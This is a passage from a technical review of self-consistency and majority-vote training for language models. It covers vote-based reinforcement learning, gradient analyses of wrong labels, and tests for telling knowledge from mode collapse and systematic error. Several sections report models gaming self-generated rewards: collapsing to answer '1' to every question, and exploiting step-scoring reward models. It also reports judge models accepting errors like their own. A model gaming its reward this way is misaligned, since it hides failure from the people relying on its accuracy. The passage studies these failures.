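A round of training that reached its optimum would therefore multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the example with five answers, A starts with a probability of 0.40. With β = 1, this would rise to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.99 after five. A would rise just as fast if B were correct, as it does when the answer masses are raised to a power, and B would fall from 0.30 to 0.005 over the five rounds.

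Real training takes only a small step towards the optimum in each round. According to a theorem by He and colleagues, the probability of the initial majority answer still approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its probability. Strictly, the steps must also not shrink too quickly, because a probability that rises in every round could still level off below 1. The same answer is likely to keep winning if each vote has many samples. With only eight samples, B could win the first few votes by luck and then stay ahead.

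In the limit, the model produces only derivations that reach the majority answer, and their probabilities relative to one another are the same as in the original model. This is Dymetman's filtered model, except that the filter keeps derivations of the majority answer instead of the correct one.

He et al. also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, which also sharpens the distribution. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer that greedy decoding already gave, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

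### Gains on whole test sets

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, and that single responses became more accurate than the majority vote had been before training. Some of this improvement must have come from training on other questions. If training on one question did not affect the answers to others, a single response could at best become as accurate as the original vote.

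Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of math problems and tested it on AIME and AMC problems that weren't in the training data. With each set, the accuracy of single responses peaked at about twice the base model's. For two of the sets, this peak matched the accuracy from training on reference answers. For DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, it was 75% of the final accuracy from training on reference answers.

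Wilson and colleagues collected eight such results from three papers, in which training on majority votes produced 55% to 111% of the gain from training on reference answers. The two figures above 100% come from TTRL and overstate its success, because TTRL trained on the test questions and the comparison method did not. Most of the models also belong to the Qwen family, which can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so the votes may not account for all of the gain.

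The model's earlier training matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen models trained on math or science with rewards they generated themselves improved on new questions, but Llama models didn't. A small Llama model did improve when the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning.

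Higher accuracy can also come with a loss of variety. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied vote-based training to Llama-3.2-3B on test questions. On AMC problems, the average accuracy of a response rose from 17.5% to 21.1%, but the share of problems with at least one correct response among eight fell from 49.4% to 31.3%. The model became more consistent, but on many problems it no longer produced the correct answer it had occasionally given before.

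### Collapse to a single answer

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, accuracy on the test problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's output distribution moved sharply away from the original. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with a few unrelated words or symbols and a boxed 1. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1.

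A model can maximize this reward by always giving the same answer, because all its samples then agree on every question. Since every response to a question gets the same reward, the weights in the update are all zero, and the reward no longer changes the model.

Ye and colleagues tracked such a collapse in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a possible 2 (one point for agreement and one for a readable answer). By the end, the model answered 1 to nearly every question, which matched the reference answer only about 2.4% of the time.

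The model's written reasoning can stay correct after its final answer stops depending on it. In one problem, the model had to find the sum of the two values of x at which a fraction has vertical asymptotes. It solved the equation, found −2/3 and −1, and added them to get −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-made reward, including voting and several measures of confidence. Voting was among the slowest to degrade. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Tuning could delay the collapse, but even with the most stable settings it came at around 1,000 updates. They conclude that these rewards work only while the model's confidence matches correctness.

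Models also differ in how long they can train on their own majority answers before collapsing. In a comparison of seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on reference answers. He et al. therefore suggest using the time to collapse as a test of which models are worth training. The test needed less than a fifth of the tokens and no reference answers.

The researchers call eventual collapse inevitable, but some of their models hadn't collapsed after 600 updates. Training on 512 or more questions caused a collapse, while training on 32 or 128 didn't. With 32 questions, the model soon gives the same answer every time it samples a given question, so it has little left to learn and stays close to its original distribution. With a large set, training keeps reaching questions on which the samples still disagree, and always answering 1 raises the reward on all of them.

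### Wrong majorities on hard questions

Majority answers are wrong more often on harder questions. In Wilson and colleagues' tests of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the majority of 64 samples was wrong on 49% of the MATH-500 problems at the highest difficulty level and, calculated from their overall figures, on about 17% of the rest. Shafayat and colleagues also saw collapse sooner on DAPO than on an easier training set, where it took more than two passes through the data. They suggest that on hard questions, a model learns to be consistent more easily than it learns to solve the problem.

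When the majority answer to a question is wrong, training on it can remove the correct answer from the model's samples. If the correct answer's probability has fallen to 0.05, it appears in a set of eight samples only about a third of the time, and even then the update lowers its probability further. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hongxiang Lin and others on the period when this happens, which the paper's title calls the "correct-answer extinction window". A majority vote can't bring the answer back, but training on other questions might.

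### How wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue that analysing one question at a time is a mistake, because the model uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every question. Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the parameters, and each update adds up the gradients from the whole batch.

A question's own gradient has little effect on the model's answer to that question. With 64 to 128 questions per update, it accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question for two Qwen3 models. For a Llama model with 64 questions per update, it accounted for 0.83%. The rest of the change came from the other questions. In the first training batch of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the vote-based update still made a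 correct response more likely on 82% of them.

Whether wrong labels do harm then depends on whether their effects cancel. If each wrong label moves the parameters in an unrelated direction, those changes largely cancel, while the changes from correct labels reinforce one another. Similarly, a hundred steps in unrelated directions end about ten steps from the start, instead of the hundred they would cover in a single direction.

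To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) G_true + E,

where G_true is the update from reference answers on the same responses and E is at right angles to it. The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage works like a lower learning rate, so it slows training without changing its direction. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true. After 20 updates, the Qwen3 model had a shrinkage of 0.020 and a misdirection of 0.239. The vote-based update therefore delivered 98% of the true one and pointed about 14° away from it.

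The misdirection depends on how similar the errors are to one another:

R² = ε (k_e/k_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. For a single question, k_e is the typical size of the error and k_g is the typical size of the true gradient. The alignment ρ_e measures how closely the errors point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures this for the true gradients. Each alignment is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

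Suppose half the majority answers are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, increasing the batch from 256 questions to 10,000 lowers R from 0.29 to 0.05. If the errors also have an alignment of 0.02, the same increase lowers R only from 0.54 to 0.50. A larger batch can therefore cancel unrelated errors, even when there are many of them, but it can't remove a shared error.

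Wilson and colleagues measured these alignments in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training. The average alignment of the true gradients was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the others. The average alignment of the errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about the same as for a random reward.

### The gradient comparison on five models

Wilson and colleagues split the questions into random halves and compared the vote-based update from one half with the true update (the one based on reference answers) from the other. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two true updates differ in direction if they use different questions, so the researchers used the cosine between the true updates from both halves as a benchmark.

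They then estimated what the cosine would be without the noise from using a limited set of questions. The corrected cosine is X/√(YZ), where X is the cosine between vote-based and true updates, Y is the cosine between two true updates, and Z is the cosine between two vote-based updates. Sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | True against true | Votes against true | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
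|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

For all five models, the results are consistent with vote-based and true updates pointing in the same direction on average. The evidence is strongest for the smaller Qwen3 model. The intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to allow an angle of about 20° between the two updates.

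The comparison leaves out questions on which the responses were all correct or all wrong, because the true update is zero there. When all the responses were wrong, a vote could only reward an error. When Wilson and colleagues put the excluded questions back for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The update also became larger, so by their formulas its angle to the true update grew only from about 22° to 28°.

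### Random errors and shared errors

In a further experiment on the smallest Qwen3 model, Wilson and colleagues separated the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their similarity. They started from correct rewards and reversed some of them, either at random or by the same rule on every question, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine between the resulting updates and the true update.

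| Rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Reversing each reward at random with probability ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε. At 30%, the update shrinks to two fifths of its size but keeps its direction, though the 30% estimate is noisy. When the errors instead follow the shared rule, they all favour short responses, and reversing 30% of the rewards made the update point slightly away from the true one.

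Majority voting scored 0.997 on the same responses, and 7.5% of its rewards were wrong. Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen response scored 0.961, because this favours frequent answers on every question. A separate model trained to score responses reached 0.982, although its errors were more aligned with one another than those of the shared rule. The harm a reward does therefore depends on the size of its errors as well as their alignment, as the formula for R implies.

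### Why true labels still end ahead

Updates based on majority votes and updates based on reference answers can be nearly identical at each step and still lead to different models. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once on votes and once on reference answers, with the same questions in the same order. After 20 updates, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points in the model trained on votes and 26.2 points in the model trained on reference answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples had risen by only 2.6 points in the first model, compared with 9.9 points in the second.

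Training on votes therefore achieved about 90% of the gain for single responses, but only about a quarter of the gain for the majority vote. We would expect roughly this result if the training mostly moved probability towards answers that were already the most common.

Training did change some of the model's majority answers. Of the 66 hardest-level problems with a wrong majority answer before training, 13 (19.7%) had a correct one afterwards. Drawing new samples from the same model produced such a change only 7.3% of the time. Of the 68 problems with a correct majority answer before training, 3 had a wrong one afterwards. Only one of these problems appeared in the training set, and two others closely resembled training problems, so the improvement came mostly from training on other questions.

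Small shared errors may explain part of the remaining gap. Over nine consecutive updates, the errors of different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true gradients, so they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Larger batches might not help. When Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 questions, the vote-trained model still seemed to lag, although chance could explain the difference.

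### Specific to one question, or shared

Researchers disagree about whether a model's wrong answers push its parameters in unrelated directions or in the same one. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors early in training and found them unrelated. Ye and colleagues argue that vote-based training creates a shared error, which grows until it dominates.

In a simplified model of this training, each possible final answer has a parameter that sets its popularity across all questions. If the answer 1 gets slightly more votes than other answers, the updates raise its popularity on every question. It then gets more votes, and the next updates raise its popularity further. Training on reference answers would interrupt this loop, because it penalises 1 wherever 1 is wrong. The penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent the collapse, because changing a few answer tokens adds much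 less to that penalty than changing hundreds of reasoning tokens.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues still rewarded agreement but left the answer tokens out of the update, so that it changed only the probabilities of the reasoning and formatting tokens. Training remained stable for ten passes through the data, and the collapse returned when they put the answer tokens back. Giving those tokens a quarter of their usual weight was safe, but half caused a gradual decline and three quarters caused a rapid collapse.

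The two accounts may describe different periods of the same process. Wilson and colleagues ran training for 26 updates and didn't analyse the period after update 15 in which the vote-trained model's entropy rose sharply. The DAPO run that Shafayat and colleagues describe peaked hundreds of updates later. Errors could be unrelated at first and become shared as one answer becomes more common.

Small batches could also contribute to the collapse, but they can't fully explain it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the part of the true gradients shared across questions outweighs the question-specific part in batches of more than about 43 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per update, though with another model. But Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model with 128 questions per update, and it still collapsed.

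He et al. also found that training on wrong answers can help on other questions. They picked 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained the model using its majority answers as labels. After 100 updates, every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC problems had improved. This is hard to explain if training on a question affects only that question. But Qwen models can also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so the result doesn't show that the wrong labels themselves taught the model to reason.

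Nobody has yet tracked how the alignment of the errors changes over a full collapse. If Ye and colleagues are right, this alignment should rise before accuracy starts to fall.

### Rephrased questions and other remedies

One remedy is to ask the same question in different words and use the majority answer to one version as the training label for the other. This helps when a wrong answer depends on the wording. It can't correct a misconception that affects both versions, and if a model answered 1 to every question, its answers would still match the labels. Ye and colleagues compared this method with plain majority voting and with their own method, which leaves the answer tokens out of the update and adds a comparison of pairs of solutions. The table gives each method's average score on nine benchmarks.

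| Model | Before training | Plain votes | Rephrased questions | Answer tokens left out | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Rephrasing beat plain votes for only one of the three models, and accuracy with rephrasing also eventually fell in longer training. The comparison favors the methods that collapse, because Ye and colleagues used reference answers on a validation set to pick the best point in training for each method.

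Freezing the labels also breaks the feedback loop. Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority answers from the original model before training, and the results were stable and about as good as with updated labels. However, Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 updates, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as current labels but delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current labels. Freezing the labels may therefore make training safer but slower.

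Training on easier questions delays collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO questions where the model's samples agreed most, and saw no collapse in three passes. Selecting questions this way requires no reference answers. Agreement on these questions was soon close to 90%, so there was little further agreement to reward, and they warn that longer training could still fail.

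An outside check helps only if the model can't learn to exploit it. Ye and colleagues tried three models that score each step of the reasoning. With all three, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within roughly 40 updates. A program that runs code or checks a formal proof is much harder to exploit, but many questions can't be checked this way.

He and colleagues tested a check that falls between these two, on puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, which is easier than finding them. Its judgements became less accurate around update 200 and then recovered, while its accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts, so even on an easily checked task the method depended on how well the model could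 follow instructions.

A small set of reference answers can at least show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best. Stopping then avoids the collapse but also ends the improvement.

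## Tests that separate knowledge, mode collapse and systematic error

If nine of ten samples give the same answer to a question, this suggests that the model's probability of giving that answer is between about 0.55 and almost 1, but the samples alone don't show why. The model may know the answer, training may have narrowed its outputs, or the model may favour a mistake. These explanations imply different results when someone changes the prompt, compares models or checks the answer.

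| Test | Knowledge | Mode collapse | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the base model | Same answer often leads, by less | Several answers share the probability | Same wrong answer may already lead |
| Raise the temperature or ask for several candidates | Answer stays in front | Other plausible answers appear | Wrong answer usually stays in front |
| Shuffle the options or rephrase | Same content wins | Winner may change if its lead was small before the collapse | A misconception survives, a preference for a letter doesn't |
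| Simulate independent votes | Doesn't apply, as the test uses wrong answers only | Reproduces the agreement if the favoured answer is stable | Same prediction as for collapse |
| Ask other model families | Capable models mostly agree | Others may favour different answers | Others agree if the error is widespread |
| Use a separate verifier | Accepts the answer | Accepts it only if it happens to be right | Rejects it, unless the verifier shares the error |
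| Mark a labelled sample | Accuracy is high where agreement is high | Agreement exceeds accuracy | Some unanimous answers are wrong, however many samples one draws |

A result can fit more than one column, partly because a model can collapse onto an error.

### Asking the base model

If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.40 and the post-trained model gives it 0.90, post-training produced most of the agreement. The increase could still reflect knowledge, because a model also becomes more consistent when it stops making mistakes. One could test this by collecting many questions whose leading answer rose from about 0.40 to about 0.90 and checking those answers against reference answers. About 40% will be correct if the base model was calibrated and training only sharpened its distribution, and about 90% if training taught the model to solve the questions. Liu's comparison of base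 and post-trained models measured only how much the distribution narrowed.

If the base model already gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.85, post-training can't be the main cause of the agreement, and a falsehood or shortcut in the original training text becomes a more likely explanation.

Most commercial developers don't release their base models. When a base model is available, it may need a different prompt because it hasn't learned to follow instructions, and the prompt can change the answers as well as post-training. Althoubi avoided such differences by switching reasoning on and off in the same weights, but this tests the effect of reasoning, not post-training.

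### Asking for more variety

Raising the temperature is the easiest test, but it reveals little when the answer is a single token. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25, whether the leading answer is known, collapsed or mistaken. When the model reasons at length, a higher temperature also changes the intermediate steps, so an answer that is still the most common doesn't depend on one exact derivation. However, a high enough temperature will also disrupt correct reasoning.

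Some evidence suggests that the extra variety is shallow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and others in which changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix a model's lack of variety. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ali that repeated samples from one model at a raised temperature varied across questions in at most one way that could be distinguished from noise.

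Asking for several candidates in one reply often works better, as it did for jokes and random numbers. If a model that always answers B lists A, B and C as serious possibilities, its single answers didn't show all of its uncertainty. However, a model may list alternatives only because the prompt asks for them. A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital can still list Sydney and Melbourne when asked for three candidates.

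Restoring variety to a model's answers also doesn't show which one is right. If the model ranks them itself, it will probably put the answer it gave most often before first. The list is useful mainly to someone who can check it. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models generated four answers per question. Someone who could always recognise a correct answer would have beaten the majority vote by 18 points on JEEBench (a set of Indian engineering entrance problems), 12 points on MATH-500 and 6 points on GSM8K.

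### Shuffling the options and rephrasing the question

Shuffling the answer options separates an answer's content from its position. If a model picks C because of what C contains, it should pick the same content when it moves to another letter. In Ding's shuffling test, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed with the same content on only about a third of the questions. On the rest, high agreement in one order was as much evidence about the order of the options as about the question's subject.

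Mini's majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the size of the drop is less certain because the 95% intervals (0.35–0.65 and 0.19–0.41) overlap. The accuracy of gpt-4.1 fell only from 0.46 to 0.39.

Rephrasing a question also tests whether the answer depends on its wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy changed only modestly, but models switched between right and wrong answers on up to about 23% of questions. They often answered at least one version correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't use it reliably. A user without the reference answer wouldn't know which answer was correct.

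Ding's data contain a natural experiment of this kind, because the students wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues paired runs of 50 samples in which gpt-4.1-mini answered the same question for different students. The majority answers differed in 40% of the GPQA-Diamond pairs and 82% of the AIME pairs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one GPQA run agreed, the other run had a different majority answer 17% of the time. So even if nine samples from one prompt match, another prompt for the same question may produce a different answer.

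A model repeats a misconception even when the question is rephrased, because the training text states the misconception in many wordings. For example, "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" and "Can knuckle-cracking damage the joints over time?" both lead to the same popular claim. So although an answer that changes with the wording is suspect, a consistent answer may be either knowledge or a well-established error.

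### Simulating independent votes

When samples agree on a wrong answer, the model may assign that answer a high probability on that question. If it gives answer B a probability of 0.90, ten independent samples will mostly be B. Alternatively, the samples in a run may agree more than the model's usual probabilities predict, which would mean that something else contributes to the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the agreement the usual preferences explain. A run is a set of samples for one question, and the method needs at least two runs per question:

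1. Set aside a run whose majority answer is wrong.
2. From the other runs on that question, estimate how often the model is right and how often it gives each wrong answer.
3. Simulate many runs of independent votes with those probabilities, and keep the simulated runs whose majority answer is also wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

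The result is the coverage ratio,

φ = (simulated agreement in wrong runs) / (observed agreement in wrong runs).

A ratio of 1 means that a stable preference for certain wrong answers reproduces all the agreement. The paper first divides both quantities by a measure of how often each wrong option would come up by chance, but this measure cancels out in the ratio.

As a small case, suppose there are three votes per run, and the other runs gave the wrong answer B 60% of the time and the correct answer 40%. Three independent votes are all B with probability 0.216, and exactly two are B with probability 0.432. The average agreement in simulated wrong runs is therefore

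(0.216 × 1 + 0.432 × 2/3) / 0.648 = 0.78.

If the real wrong runs also average 0.78, the coverage ratio is 1. If they are all unanimous, it is 0.78.

Differences between prompts can push the coverage ratio below 1 even when the votes within each run are independent. Suppose the model answers B every time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. B's overall share is still 60%, but the real wrong runs now come mostly from the first half and average 0.97 agreement, so the coverage ratio falls to 0.80.

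Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Ding's data and to new samples from five open models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Five open models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

For the open models, stable preferences explain essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. The ratios are slightly above 1 because the preferences were estimated from only three other runs, and a noisy estimate tends to look more concentrated than the true distribution. In simulated data with known preferences, the ratio was 1.00.

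Low accuracy alone doesn't explain why the gpt-4.1 models have lower ratios on AIME. The largest open model got 22% of its AIME samples right, which is within the gpt-4.1 models' range, but its ratio was 1.04.

The contrast may have nothing to do with the models, however. The gpt-4.1 runs all came from students with different prompts and unrecorded model versions, while the open-model runs all used one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Model family and sampling procedure changed together, so these data can't separate their effects. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from run to run, the simulated agreement on AIME rose to 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed level. Variation between runs could therefore easily account for the gap, but the overshoot also means that this simulation describes the data poorly. Sampling gpt-4.1 under the fixed procedure would help separate the effect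 of the model from that of the procedure.

A ratio near 1 also doesn't show why the model prefers B. The cause might be a misconception in its training text, or post-training that sharpened a weak preference. Identifying the wrong runs requires reference answers, so the method can describe a model's errors on a test set but can't classify a new answer.

### Asking other models

If a second model from another company gives the same answer, that is stronger evidence that the answer is correct when the models rarely make the same mistakes.

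Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models and mostly older general-knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that in extreme cases all 37 models it compared chose the same wrong answer, though some of those questions may have had faulty reference answers.

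Random choice is a weak baseline because models may share habits unrelated to a question's content. If two models both choose A for 60% of their wrong answers and split the rest evenly between B and C, they will match 44% of the time by chance, instead of 33%. Ding therefore shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often the model chooses each letter but breaks any link to particular questions. The table compares gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions.

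| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected after shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The matches exceed what shared letter preferences would produce, though clearly for only two of the three models. The models also gave these shared wrong answers consistently, with average agreement among each model's own samples of about 0.85 for gpt-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. Either shared misconceptions or faulty reference answers would explain this. There were six questions that all four models got wrong, and on one of these they all chose D when the reference answer was B.

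Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what a second model adds. Two models judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. Accuracy can therefore matter more than having a different kind of model.

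The two correlations are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models within a family and across families, using one type of probe on 15 open models. The rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across families, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Agreement from a model in a different family is some evidence that an answer is correct, but choosing a different family doesn't by itself prevent shared errors.

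### What unlabelled answers can't establish

Some tests can detect errors without reference answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

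Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four, they might accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct judgement. In the experiments, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The method finds the fewest errors in consistent models, which people are most inclined to trust.

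Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled judgements can't show how many of these hidden errors there are. Suppose both models accept one claim in a pair and reject the other. They are both right if the accepted claim is true and both wrong if it is false, but their recorded judgements are the same either way, so any calculation that uses only those judgements must give the same result in both cases.

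The same argument applies to nine matching samples. Changing the reference answer from A to B changes none of the samples, so no statistic computed from them alone can show whether A is correct. Similarly, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), an error shared by all judges can't be identified from their scores and disagreements without an outside reference or further assumptions. For example, if every judge rates a bad answer two points too high, the differences between their scores stay the same.

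Tests without labels can therefore show that an answer depends on the order of the options, that a model contradicts itself, or that post-training narrowed its outputs. Labels are needed to determine whether a stable answer is knowledge or a misconception, what share of agreed answers is correct, and whether narrowing removed mostly mistakes. Some statistical methods estimate error rates from agreement alone, but they typically assume that different models' errors are independent, which is false when models share misconceptions.

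### Using a separate verifier

A verifier checks a proposed answer instead of adding another answer to a vote. For code or a formal proof, it can be a program whose result doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to the answer. For most other questions, the verifier is another model, whose errors also affect the result.

Agrawal and colleagues work out how reliable a verifier must be to overturn a vote. Let Λ be the chance that it approves a correct answer divided by the chance that it approves a wrong one. If the verifier approves a minority answer, switching to that answer is worthwhile only if

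Λ > (odds that the majority answer is correct) / (odds that the minority answer is correct).

On some GSM8K development questions, answers with three of four votes were correct 77.8% of the time and those with one vote 9.7% of the time, so Λ had to exceed about 32. With a nine-to-one split, Λ would have to exceed 441 if answers with nine votes were correct 90% of the time and those with one vote 2% of the time.

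The small models failed this test when they checked their own answers. Their approval had a Λ of only 1.6 on GSM8K, compared with 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a majority vote among four samples. The structured check required the verifier to quote the facts and conditions behind each solution, while the free-form check put no constraints on its reasoning.

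| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, structured check | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured check | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form check | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

Half the questions were altered versions chosen partly because gpt-oss-120b solved them, but the improvements also appeared on the unaltered half. A larger uncertainty is whether the improvements came from verification itself or from gpt-oss-120b having more knowledge, because Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy when it answered the questions itself.

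To save computing time, the method called the verifier only when the samples disagreed. On JEEBench, all the samples agreed on only 10% of the questions, but 46.2% of those answers were wrong, and the verifier never checked them. A verifier that can only choose among the samples couldn't have corrected them, though it might have flagged them as doubtful.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) shows where a verifier is most useful. Korman trained a second copy of a small model to estimate how likely a chain of reasoning is, given the question and the final answer, using solutions labelled correct or incorrect. The verifier then chose among 32 samples per question on GSM8K and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method chose a correct sample, counting only questions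 with both correct and incorrect samples.

| Correct samples | Countdown, vote | Countdown, verifier | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 38.8 | 92.9 | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| A majority | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 92.7 |

The verifier did much better than voting where correct samples were a minority. When they were a majority, it added almost nothing on Countdown and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Over all the GSM8K questions compared, it scored 76.5% and voting scored 75.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. GSM8K is the more relevant test, because a simple program can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic. A user who sees nine matching samples doesn't know which row of the table applies.

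A model is a poor verifier of another model's answers if the two make the same errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, and that strong reasoning models benefited most from verifiers of another family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Gorbett and colleagues found a weaker case for using a different family, but in their experiment both models judged fixed claims, whereas a verifier that reads a solution from a model like itself may accept the same faulty reasoning. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe is another way to use a second model, and it too needs labelled training examples.

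### Measuring accuracy at each level of agreement

The most direct test is to check a sample of the model's answers against reference answers and measure how often the majority answer is correct at each level of agreement. If 90 of 100 answers with nine matching samples are correct, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If 18 of 20 are correct, the range is 70% to 97%. The questions have to resemble those the model will answer later, because the relationship between agreement and accuracy differs so much between models and tests. Zhang and colleagues found in Ding's data that the majority answer in the runs with the highest agreement was correct 83% of the time for gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning on AIME, but 42% for gpt-4.1.

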